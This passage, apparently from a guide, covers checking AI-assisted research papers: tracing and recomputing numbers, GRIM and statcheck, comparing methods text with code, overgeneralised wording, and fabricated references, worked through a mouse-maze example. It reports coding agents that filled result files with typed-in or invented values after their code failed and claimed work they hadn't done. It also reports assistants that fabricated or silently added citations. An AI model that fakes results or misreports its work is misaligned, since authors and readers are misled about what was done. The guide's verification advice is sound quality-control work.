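| 3.42 errors, drug mice | results/errors_summary.csv, control row, mean_errors | Control, 12 mice | Mean | Contradicted: the drug mean is 3.10 |
| 34.0 s, drug mice | data/latency.csv, drug rows, mean_s | Drug, 10 or 12 mice | Mean | None until the author knows which mice it includes |

The second entry would have looked complete without a column for the group.

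Some recent papers keep records of this kind for every number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) has a ledger that links each sentence and table cell containing a number to a file and line. Software confirmed that every cited cell matched the saved results, but no independent person had yet signed off on the rows. Software that compares only the values would accept 3.42 for the drug mice if the ledger pointed to the control row.

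*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) adds a rule that any number missing from the ledger counts as wrong until someone adds a row for it. Its ledger also lists withdrawn values beside their replacements, such as +0.82, which became −0.28 after a better-matched comparison. This helps because an AI assistant may copy the old value back in from an earlier draft.

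An agent can do much of the clerical work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. The paper doesn't give an error rate for the links, so an author would still have to open each file to confirm the group and the statistic.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, to prevent these errors. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they haven't tested it. In the mouse paper, the script could save the two means as "errors_control_mean" and "errors_drug_mean", and the draft could insert each value by name. If the assistant uses the control mean in a sentence about the drug mice, the number will still be wrong, but the author can see the mistake in the draft's source text without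 opening a data file.

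## Recomputing results and comparing the methods text with the code

Tracing a number to a results file shows where the paper got it, but the file may contain a value that no experiment produced. To find out, the author needs to recompute the number from the data, which is called re-derivation. The methods section needs a similar check against the code and lab records, because an assistant can accurately describe a procedure that nobody carried out.

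### Results that no experiment produced

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could reproduce the computations in 30 published physics papers. Each agent received a paper and instructions, wrote the code from scratch and saved its results as data files. Physicists had already reproduced every paper, so the correct results were available for grading. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. A successful reproduction required a score above 90% on every measure, and none of the six agents achieved this for any paper.

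In several tasks, simulations crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. Instead of finding the cause, agents filled the output files with simplified approximations, values typed into the code or curves fitted by hand. The instructions had banned typed-in results, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents follow early instructions less closely during long runs. The paper doesn't report how often agents substituted results in these ways.

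One of these tasks used a method for simulating chains of quantum particles. The method builds a rough solution in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve it. The sweep stage in one agent's code only repeated the warm-up. The figure scripts drew exponential curves with decay rates typed into the code instead of using the simulation. The data in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. An author could have traced every number in a paper to these files without discovering the errors.

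*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The figure is based on ten machine-learning tasks that Claude Code attempted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Language models graded the work and judged that the reported results in eight of the tasks came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since. In the execution logs, the agent tended to invent results after its code had failed to run, even when instructed not to.

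Human reviewers noticed some of these cases from the paper alone. For example, one paper gave a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. The language models, which could also inspect the code, found more.

Typed-in results were much rarer in the newer benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, though agents there often claimed work they hadn't done. Those agents were newer and also started with the original paper's code, so we can't tell from the two benchmarks whether typed-in results became rarer because agents were more honest or because they had an easier starting point.

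An author can test a results file by moving it to another folder and running the script again. If the script doesn't recreate the file, the saved values came from somewhere else. A script with the results typed into it would pass this test, so the author should also change one value in a copy of the data. Adding 10 seconds to one drug mouse's latency should raise the mean of the ten mice by 1 second. If the mean stays the same, the script isn't using that measurement.

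### Recalculating the mouse paragraph

For the mouse paper, re-derivation takes four steps:

1. Start from the earliest record. The column mean_s in data/latency.csv already contains averages, so the author goes back to the time of each trial.
2. Remove the two excluded mice and count the animals left in each group.
3. Calculate each number in a spreadsheet or a short new script, before looking at the draft.
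4. Round the result to the same number of decimals as the draft, compare the two, and enter both in the ledger.

Rerunning the original script is quicker and shows whether the saved results come from the current code. But it repeats any mistake in that code, so the third step requires a new calculation.

Suppose a later draft also states that the drug shortened latency by 22%. The author's results might be:

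| In the draft | Recalculated | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 41.5 s and 34.0 s | 41.5 s for 12 control mice, 34.0 s for 10 drug mice | Correct |
| 22% shorter latency | 7.5 ÷ 41.5 = 18% | Wrong base |
| 22 degrees of freedom | 19.4 | Wrong |
| p = 0.03 | 0.03 | Correct |
| 3.42 errors, drug mice | 31 ÷ 10 = 3.10 | Wrong group |

The first row settles which mice the 34.0 s describes, a question the ledger had left open.

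The two means differ by 7.5 seconds. A reduction is measured against the starting value, here the control mean of 41.5 seconds, so the reduction is 18%. Dividing the difference by the drug mean of 34.0 seconds gives 22%, which is how much longer the control mice took than the drug mice. Searching the files wouldn't have exposed this error, because nobody had saved either percentage.

The degrees of freedom need more care. Student's t-test would give 20 for 22 mice, but the laboratory used Welch's test, in which the figure also depends on how much each group varies. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the degrees of freedom are

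> *ν* = (*a* + *b*)² ÷ (*a*² ÷ (*n*₁ − 1) + *b*² ÷ (*n*₂ − 1)), where *a* = *s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ and *b* = *s*₂² ÷ *n*₂

If the standard deviations are 7.5 s for the control mice and 7.4 s for the drug mice, then *a* is 4.69, *b* is 5.48 and *ν* is 19.4. The test statistic *t* is the difference between the means divided by √(*a* + *b*), which is 7.5 ÷ 3.19 = 2.35. Student's test has 20 degrees of freedom for 22 mice, and Welch's test never has more than Student's, so 22 is impossible under either test.

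A correct main result doesn't guarantee that the rest of the analysis is right. In one PRBench task, an agent had to solve a full set of equations for the structure of atomic nuclei but solved a much simpler equation instead. Its total binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate. But its energies for individual particles, which depend on the terms it had left out, were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, far more than the 0.5 million the task allowed. An author who can't recalculate every result should therefore recalculate some that depend on the most unusual or difficult step.

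### What GRIM and statcheck can detect

Readers of a paper usually cannot access the data, so researchers have devised tests for impossible or inconsistent numbers in the text. An author can run these tests on a draft in minutes, but they detect only certain kinds of error.

The GRIM test checks whether a mean is possible for a given number of whole-number values. If *n* animals each made a whole number of errors, the total *k* is also a whole number. A reported mean *m* with *d* decimal places is possible only if some *k* satisfies

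> |*k* ÷ *n* − *m*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

The draft's 3.42 fails the GRIM test for ten mice, so it must come from a different number of animals. Twelve is an obvious candidate, because 41 errors across 12 mice give a mean of 3.4167, which rounds to 3.42. Both the drug group before the exclusions and the control group had 12 mice. GRIM can't distinguish between them, but the results file lists 3.42 for the control mice.

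GRIM works best for small groups. For ten mice, only ten of every hundred two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch most invented values. With 100 or more animals, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't catch any. It also doesn't apply to latency, because times don't have to be whole numbers. A mean of 3.40 errors for the drug mice would pass the test because it is possible, even though it is wrong.

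*The GRIM Test*, the paper that introduced the method, applied it to 260 articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 had data suitable for the test, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. *Kurate* (2026), which describes a system for assessing papers, mentions related tests that apply the same logic to standard deviations.

The program statcheck looks for results such as "t(48) = 1.02, p < .05", recalculates *p* from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, and reports a mismatch. In this example from the manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the recalculated value is .31, so the result is not significant, although it was reported as significant. An author can upload a draft to the statcheck website as a PDF, Word or HTML file.

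The program reads a result only if the author has reported it in full in American Psychological Association style. The mouse draft gives the degrees of freedom and *p* but no *t*, so statcheck would find nothing to check. An author could easily mistake the absence of warnings for a pass. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) describes this as the program's most serious problem and lists many common ways of writing results that statcheck doesn't detect.

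Suppose the author adds the missing value and writes "t(22) = 2.35, p = .03". The recalculated *p* is .028, which rounds to .03, so the program accepts the result. With 20 degrees of freedom, *p* would be .029, which also rounds to .03, so the program misses the wrong degrees of freedom, although counting the mice would reveal them. statcheck also doesn't check whether the test suited the data or whether anyone ran it. It raises some false alarms too, for example when an author has multiplied a *p* value to correct for testing several hypotheses.

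Within these limits, statcheck seems useful. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared two psychology journals that adopted it for peer review with two similar journals that did not. Across more than 7,000 articles, inconsistent *p* values declined much more steeply in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, so other differences between them may explain part of the decline.

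Newer software combines more checks of this kind. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes 23, including whether totals match their parts and whether the number of subjects changes between sections without explanation. The last might flag a paragraph that starts with 24 mice and reports a test on 22. But these checks all look for numbers that disagree with one another. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers in which a language model may have generated entire tables. If an assistant invents a mean, a test statistic and a *p* value that agree with one another, the only way to show that they are false is to check them against the data.

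### Letting code insert the numbers

Tools such as R Markdown and Quarto can insert results into a manuscript by name, and the analysis script recalculates them each time the author produces the document. If the author later finds a mouse recorded in the wrong group, correcting the data updates every number affected by the error.

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, extend this idea to papers written by a language model. In their system, data-to-paper, the model writes the analysis code, the system runs it, and the model writes up the results. Before the write-up, the system gives every number in the output its own label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it writes, and software rejects the text if a label is missing or doesn't match.

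Some numbers in a paper, such as the 18%, don't appear in the output because they take a further calculation. For these, the model writes a formula with a short explanation, and the software calculates the result and lists the formula in an appendix. A reader can click on a number in the finished paper to see its formula, then follow links to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the system abandons the run. This keeps an unfinished draft from being mistaken for a complete one, though an author would do better to fill the gap and continue.

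Ifargan and colleagues checked the system's papers by hand. Models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which are now several generations old, wrote all the papers in the table.

| Task | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about a public dataset and answer it | 10 | 2 had serious errors |
| Repeat a published study of newborn care | 10 | All had a correct analysis, but 2 misinterpreted it |
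| Repeat a published study on predicting breathing-tube depth in children | 10 | About 90% had errors |
| The same study with fewer prediction models to compare | 10 per version | 10% to 20% had errors |

Most of these papers came from runs without the clickable links, so the results don't show whether linking reduces errors, but they include errors that a link can't prevent. In one paper from the first task, the analysis was correct but the conclusions went beyond it. In another, the analysis was wrong, and the paper reported unfounded associations between politicians' parties and their interactions on Twitter. Every number in that paper could still have linked correctly to the code that produced it. When a person added two or three one-sentence comments during a run, usually about the code, the system also produced accurate papers for the harder version of the tube study, though Ifargan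 and colleagues tried this only three times.

A link also can't prevent a correct value from being used in the wrong sentence. If the control mean appears in a sentence about the drug mice, it still matches its own label. A formula can be wrong too, even when the links to both inputs work. Dividing 7.5 by 34.0 gives 22% every time, whether or not that is the right calculation.

The words around an inserted number don't update when the data change. If a correction made the mice given the drug slower, the paper would show the new times but still call the mice faster. So the author needs to reread each sentence that contains an inserted number after every change to the data.

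### Finding evidence for each step in the methods

In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, 52% of the verdicts were that the paper's description didn't match the code. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in papers by two earlier research systems. In more than half of the ten tasks, each system's paper described a method that its code didn't implement, such as reinforcement learning.

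To check a methods section, the author lists every statement about something the team did and looks for the line of code, log entry or lab record that shows it happened. For the mouse paper, the list might begin like this:

| Statement in the methods | Where the author looked | What was there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| We averaged latency over three trials | Timing sheets | Three times for each mouse | Confirmed |
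| We excluded two drug mice from the analysis | analysis/latency.R, line 9 | Removes D4 and D9 | Confirmed |
| We compared latency with a two-sided Welch's t-test | analysis/latency.R, line 14 | t.test on mean_s with default settings | Confirmed |
| The test included 22 mice | Log of the last run | 12 control and 10 drug mice, 19.4 degrees of freedom | Confirmed |
| The person timing the mice knew the groups | Lab book | No entry | Notes only |

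The second and third rows show whether the script drops the excluded mice and which measure it tests, two questions the notes had left open. Checking the third row also requires knowing R's defaults, because line 14 does not specify Welch's test or a two-sided test.

A line of code shows what a program would do, so the author also needs a log or output file to confirm that it ran. Names and comments in the code are weak evidence. The agent that faked the quantum simulation had written a sweep stage, and someone who checked only for its name would have concluded that the method was complete. An agent's written explanation is also weak evidence, because agents in PRBench often described a method correctly in one file and implemented something else in another.

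Authors also need to check symbols and conventions. In another PRBench task, the original paper wrote its equations in terms of a quark's mass. The agent switched to a parameter more common in current software, usually written as the Greek letter kappa. It then misread the paper's *k*, which stood for a different quantity, as kappa. Schwartz had the same trouble with Claude. An author should therefore write down what each symbol means and compare that with the variable in the code.

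Agents also filled gaps in the original papers with the most common choice, such as a standard starting value or stopping rule, much as an assistant does when it writes from sparse notes. The resulting code looked complete but often gave wrong results.

### Asking a language model to compare the paper with the code

An assistant can do this comparison much faster than a person, but it misses many discrepancies. To measure how many, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, collected cases in which a paper and its code were known to disagree. They searched more than 10,000 problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. Language models picked out likely cases, which the researchers reviewed by hand. After a final check by two models, 92 real discrepancies remained, mostly in computer science.

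To cover more fields, they also had GPT-5 alter the code behind 204 papers so that it no longer matched the text. This produced another 543 discrepancies, nearly half of them outside computer science. They left out ordinary bugs and any setting a user could change to match the paper.

They then gave each paper and its code to 22 language models and asked for a list of discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, but each found only 46.7% of them. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, though it may have had an advantage because it created them. The same companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

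The leading models were more reliable when they did report something. For 20 papers, the researchers checked by hand the reports that matched no known discrepancy, and judged 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's to be correct. Including the known cases, these papers had 129 identified discrepancies, and no model in this comparison had found more than 56% of them. The sample included only papers already known to have at least one discrepancy, so most papers probably have fewer. Each reported discrepancy is worth taking seriously, but a short list isn't evidence that the methods section is accurate.

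The models also did worse as the paper and code got longer. It may therefore help to give an assistant one part of the methods and the relevant script at a time, although Baumgärtner and Gurevych didn't test this.

The hardest discrepancies to find were steps in the code that the paper left out. Such steps would also be missing from the author's own list, which is built from the statements in the text. The author therefore also needs to go through the code and check that the paper describes every step that could change the results. Suppose latency.R had a line that replaced every time above 60 seconds with 60. Every row in the table would still be correct, but readers would not know that the times were capped. The author would need to add the cap to the methods and rerun the test without it to see whether the difference between the groups depends on it.

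## Checking that the wording is no stronger than the evidence

A paper can report its numbers and methods accurately and still draw a conclusion that goes beyond them. This is overgeneralisation, making a statement broader than its source, for example by leaving out the population studied. It is hard to notice because a few small changes to ordinary words can cause it.

### How a sentence outgrows its source

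After recomputing the results, the mouse paper's author can support this sentence: "The 10 drug mice reached the goal sooner on average than the 12 controls, which may reflect better spatial memory." Four small changes turn it into the assistant's version, and a fifth makes the claim even stronger.

| Change | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| A past result becomes a general truth | Drug mice reach the goal sooner than controls, which may reflect better spatial memory |
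| The population disappears | Drug treatment goes with a shorter time to the goal, which may reflect better spatial memory |
| An association becomes a cause | The drug shortens the time to the goal, which may reflect better spatial memory |
| The hedge disappears | The drug improves spatial memory |
| A finding becomes a recommendation | Doctors should consider the drug for patients with memory loss |

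The first change extends a result from 22 mice to mice in general, and the second could lead readers to assume that the result holds for people. The third needs more evidence than a difference between two groups, because the team has no record of how it assigned the mice, and the faster animals may have ended up in the drug group. The fourth removes "may" and the time to the goal, so readers can no longer tell that the team measured speed rather than memory. The fifth makes a claim about patients, though nobody tested any.

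Each version looks like a reasonable edit of the one before. Someone who compares only neighbouring drafts might accept all five.

### A test of 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models make some of these changes. Ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

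Two researchers coded the conclusions of every text. They called a text generalised if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained a generalised conclusion and its source did not. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the original coding. The coding didn't cover causal verbs or hedges dropped from the source, and many of the overgeneralised summaries still contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

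In one example, the original abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The model left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

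The fullest results for the newer models come from the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had generalised conclusions. The second prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
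|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline finding is that these three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This range comes from subtracting the original 20 from the first three rows, so it covers three models, three prompts and one kind of abstract.

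Across the models, asking for accuracy almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

The Claude models stayed closest to their sources, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the medical abstracts contained, one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that did differ significantly. The test therefore doesn't show that Claude's summaries were free of overgeneralisation.

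Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries of the full articles by medical experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). People who write for a less specialised audience, such as university press officers, may generalise more than these experts did.

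The paper's abstract describes the difference as "nearly five times more likely", which is itself too strong because it treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the number of cases with an outcome divided by the number without it, and for common outcomes the ratio of odds is much larger. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o gave 65 generalised conclusions where the abstracts had 20. That is 3.25 times as many, but the odds are 7.4 times as high.

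### What newer models do

Newer models have since replaced all ten models, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on 2026 models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation, but this was an informal test on a single article. Three larger studies from 2026 measured related changes.

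Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers, and a language model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. When asked to report the finding as a newspaper would, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the sentences more certain and 20% less certain, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% more certain and 24% less. GPT-5.4 more often lowered certainty, making 15% of the sentences more certain and 31% less. Plain paraphrasing, tested mainly on smaller models, also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences.

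People agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so some of these changes are debatable. The judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did. Sentences that began with low certainty were the most likely to be strengthened, and four of the five smaller models strengthened at least half of them.

An instruction to keep the original certainty, combined with two other instructions, cut the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing and from 64% to 42% in news writing. Increases and decreases also became about equally common, so the average certainty was nearly right, but an author's own conclusion could still be among the sentences that changed.

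The two studies reached different conclusions about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of zero and recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero changed the certainty of claims more often, mostly by increasing it, so an author can't rely on that setting to prevent both problems.

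Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that search the literature and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for anything that limited or contradicted the claim. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the conclusion materially overstated the evidence. On the largest question set, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Authors face the greatest risk in the introduction, where an assistant may present mixed findings as settled.

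Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite fault. They asked models to revise paragraphs from 20 computer science papers so that the text would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added unsupported caution.

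Two doctoral students checked 58 claims, most of which GPT-6 Astra had apparently retracted, against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of the changes were justified and 10 were unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 that the students checked, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong. AI reviewers nevertheless gave lower scores when another model removed the qualifications, so a good score from an AI reviewer doesn't show that the added caution is justified.

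When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did when the request was about peer review. In the older models' summaries, asking for accuracy had broadened the conclusions. The tasks differ, but asking for accuracy didn't reliably keep the wording in line with the source in either. The studies also rank the models differently, so choosing a particular assistant doesn't remove the need to check.

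### How people and models read general statements

In *Generics in science communication* (*Public Understanding of Science*, 2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked who interprets general statements most broadly. They showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. They also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fifty times each. Each conclusion had three versions: a general one, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one in the past tense and one with a hedge. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

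The table shows how ratings of the general versions differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were few such experts. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its runs, compared with 6% of the people who expressed a preference. Most people and DeepSeek preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

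The ratings don't show that the models were wrong. Many other studies support the statement about statins, so a model trained on them may be right to rate it as credible. An unpublished experiment on 22 mice has no such literature behind it. The ratings also don't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how much the rater believes it. Still, an assistant that rates general statements as especially credible may both write them and approve them when asked to check.

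Laypeople took even past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Changing "improves" to "improved" is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the sentence should also say that the result was in mice.

### When a broader statement is reasonable

Grawitch objects that whether a broader statement is an error depends on the summary's purpose. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious scientific texts, so almost any attempt to explain a finding will look like an exaggeration beside them. Readers often want a summary to interpret the result, and researchers go much further in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. Grawitch concludes that Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely summaries follow the wording of their sources but did not separate exaggeration from sensible inference.

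Peters and Chin-Yee write that they did not assess whether the evidence justified the generalisations in the original texts. A summary in the present tense may be sound if the trial was large and others have repeated it.

The objection is weaker for an author's own paper. The results section has to report what happened in this experiment, regardless of what readers might want to infer. The discussion can go further, but the author has to decide what to infer and make clear that it is an inference. When an assistant writes "the drug improves spatial memory", nobody has considered whether the result can be extended that far.

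Another possible defence is that people overgeneralise too. Of the 200 original abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 108 already had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Some of those conclusions were no doubt justified. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists often generalise automatically, without first asking whether their sample allows it. Gozel's claims about published papers were also often too broad, even though they were carefully written.

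Utrecht University's news item *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* overstates the study it reports. It states that the models produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, but the 73% figure comes from one model with one prompt, and the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate.

The assistant's changes come on top of human habits, so those habits don't justify them. The 26% to 73% range excludes conclusions that were already generalised in the originals. In the news-writing test, the journalists' versions changed the certainty of 24% of the findings, while the smaller models changed 44% to 75%. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have known more than the one sentence.

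People overgeneralise too, so the notes may already overstate the evidence. If the mouse notes had included the line "Result: drug improves memory", the assistant's sentence would match it almost word for word. Conclusions therefore need the same check against the primary material as any other claim.

### The wording check

For each conclusion, the author writes down the population, comparison, tense, causal verb and certainty, first from the primary source and then from the draft.

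| | Source | Draft: "The drug improves spatial memory" |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 22 mice in one experiment | None |
| Comparison | 10 drug mice with 12 controls | None |
| Tense | Past: the mice reached the goal sooner | Present: "improves" |
| Causal verb | None: one group was faster | "Improves" |
| Certainty | p = 0.03, group assignment unknown, timing not blinded | Stated as fact |

This example also needs a sixth line for what the team measured. The entry on that line is "time to reach the goal" for the source and "spatial memory" for the draft.

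A difference between the columns is a reason to look again, and not always an error. If the team had recorded a random assignment, "shortened the time to the goal" could be acceptable, because random assignment supports a causal reading. The author can also keep a broader statement by citing other studies that justify it. Otherwise the draft has to move towards the source. Here it might become:

> The 10 mice given the drug reached the goal sooner on average than the 12 controls. This may reflect better spatial memory, but the treated mice may simply have run faster. We have no record of how we assigned mice to groups, and the person timing them knew which mice had received the drug.

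For a claim about someone else's paper, the source column should come from the full text where possible, since the abstract may already be too broad. It helps to search, as Singha Roy and colleagues did, for both the sentence that supports the claim and anything that limits it.

A word search can find some of the conclusions to check first. *RIGOURATE* (2026) reports that more heavily overstated claims contain more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully", "completely" and "exactly". But a claim such as "the drug improves spatial memory" can be overstated without using any of them, so the author still needs to check each conclusion in the title, abstract and discussion.

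The comparison also has to catch wording that is too weak. For example, an assistant asked to prepare the paper for peer review might write "We do not claim that the drug mice were faster". In this experiment they were faster, by 7.5 seconds on average, but the reason is still uncertain. The author should therefore state the result and hedge only the explanation.

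## Checking that references exist and support the text

On 6 July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. The two authors had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn their sources' PubMed IDs (the numbers that identify articles in the PubMed biomedical database) into formatted references, and they submitted the commentary without checking the result. Citing the journal's notice, 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅* that most of the dozen or more references don't appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, against the journal's rules.

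Turning a PubMed ID into a reference is the smallest case of expanding notes into prose. The assistant starts with a single number and has to supply the authors, title, journal and year. It can't work these out from the number because no pattern connects them, as with the obscure birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. It has to look up the record or make it up, and the missing articles suggest that Copilot made up their references.

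A database lookup is the right tool for retrieving citation details because the same ID always returns the same record. PubMed's website offers a formatted citation for each article, and reference managers such as Zotero can import the details from an ID. The author still has to check that the title matches the intended paper, since one mistyped digit can produce a correctly formatted reference to a different article.

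### Three separate checks

For every reference, the author needs to check whether the cited work exists, whether the details in the reference are right, and whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. The mouse draft, for example, calls latency "a standard measure of spatial memory in rodents", which needs a source. An assistant might supply any of these:

| What the author finds | Exists | Details right | Supports the sentence | What to do |
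|---|---|---|---|---|
| No database or journal lists the article | No | – | – | Delete the reference and look for evidence on the claim |
| A review of maze tests calls latency a standard measure, but the PubMed ID leads to a paper on kidney disease | Yes | No | Yes | Correct the ID |
| The details are right, but the paper reports one experiment on how fast rats swim | Yes | Yes | No | Find another source or change the claim |

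Checking that a paper exists and that its details are correct doesn't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If the draft had called latency a poor measure of spatial memory, the paper on swimming rats would still exist, and the details in the reference would still be correct.

It helps to check a reference's details before reading the paper to see whether it supports the claim. An author who follows a wrong ID may read the wrong paper and reject a good source.

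### A false reference in an AI researcher's own paper

Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one paper, the journal asked about a reference. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that the tool had silently added a source that didn't exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

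Topaz doesn't mention in these accounts whether he had checked the reference list before submitting, but he had asked for polishing, so he had little reason to expect a new source. Comparing the reference list before and after each edit would reveal an added source, even when the edit was supposed to change only the grammar.

Editors, despite their expertise, can also publish fake references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (November 2026) reported that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* could not explain how several fake references had got into their own editorial.

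### Two audits of invented references

The experience led Topaz to audit nearly 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. He and his colleagues published the audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. Where they differed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the remaining titles. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from all four, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

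Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some papers have several, so the share of affected papers is lower. It rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were invented without deciding which ones. They searched two large indexes for the titles of 111 million references. They then used a language model to set aside non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

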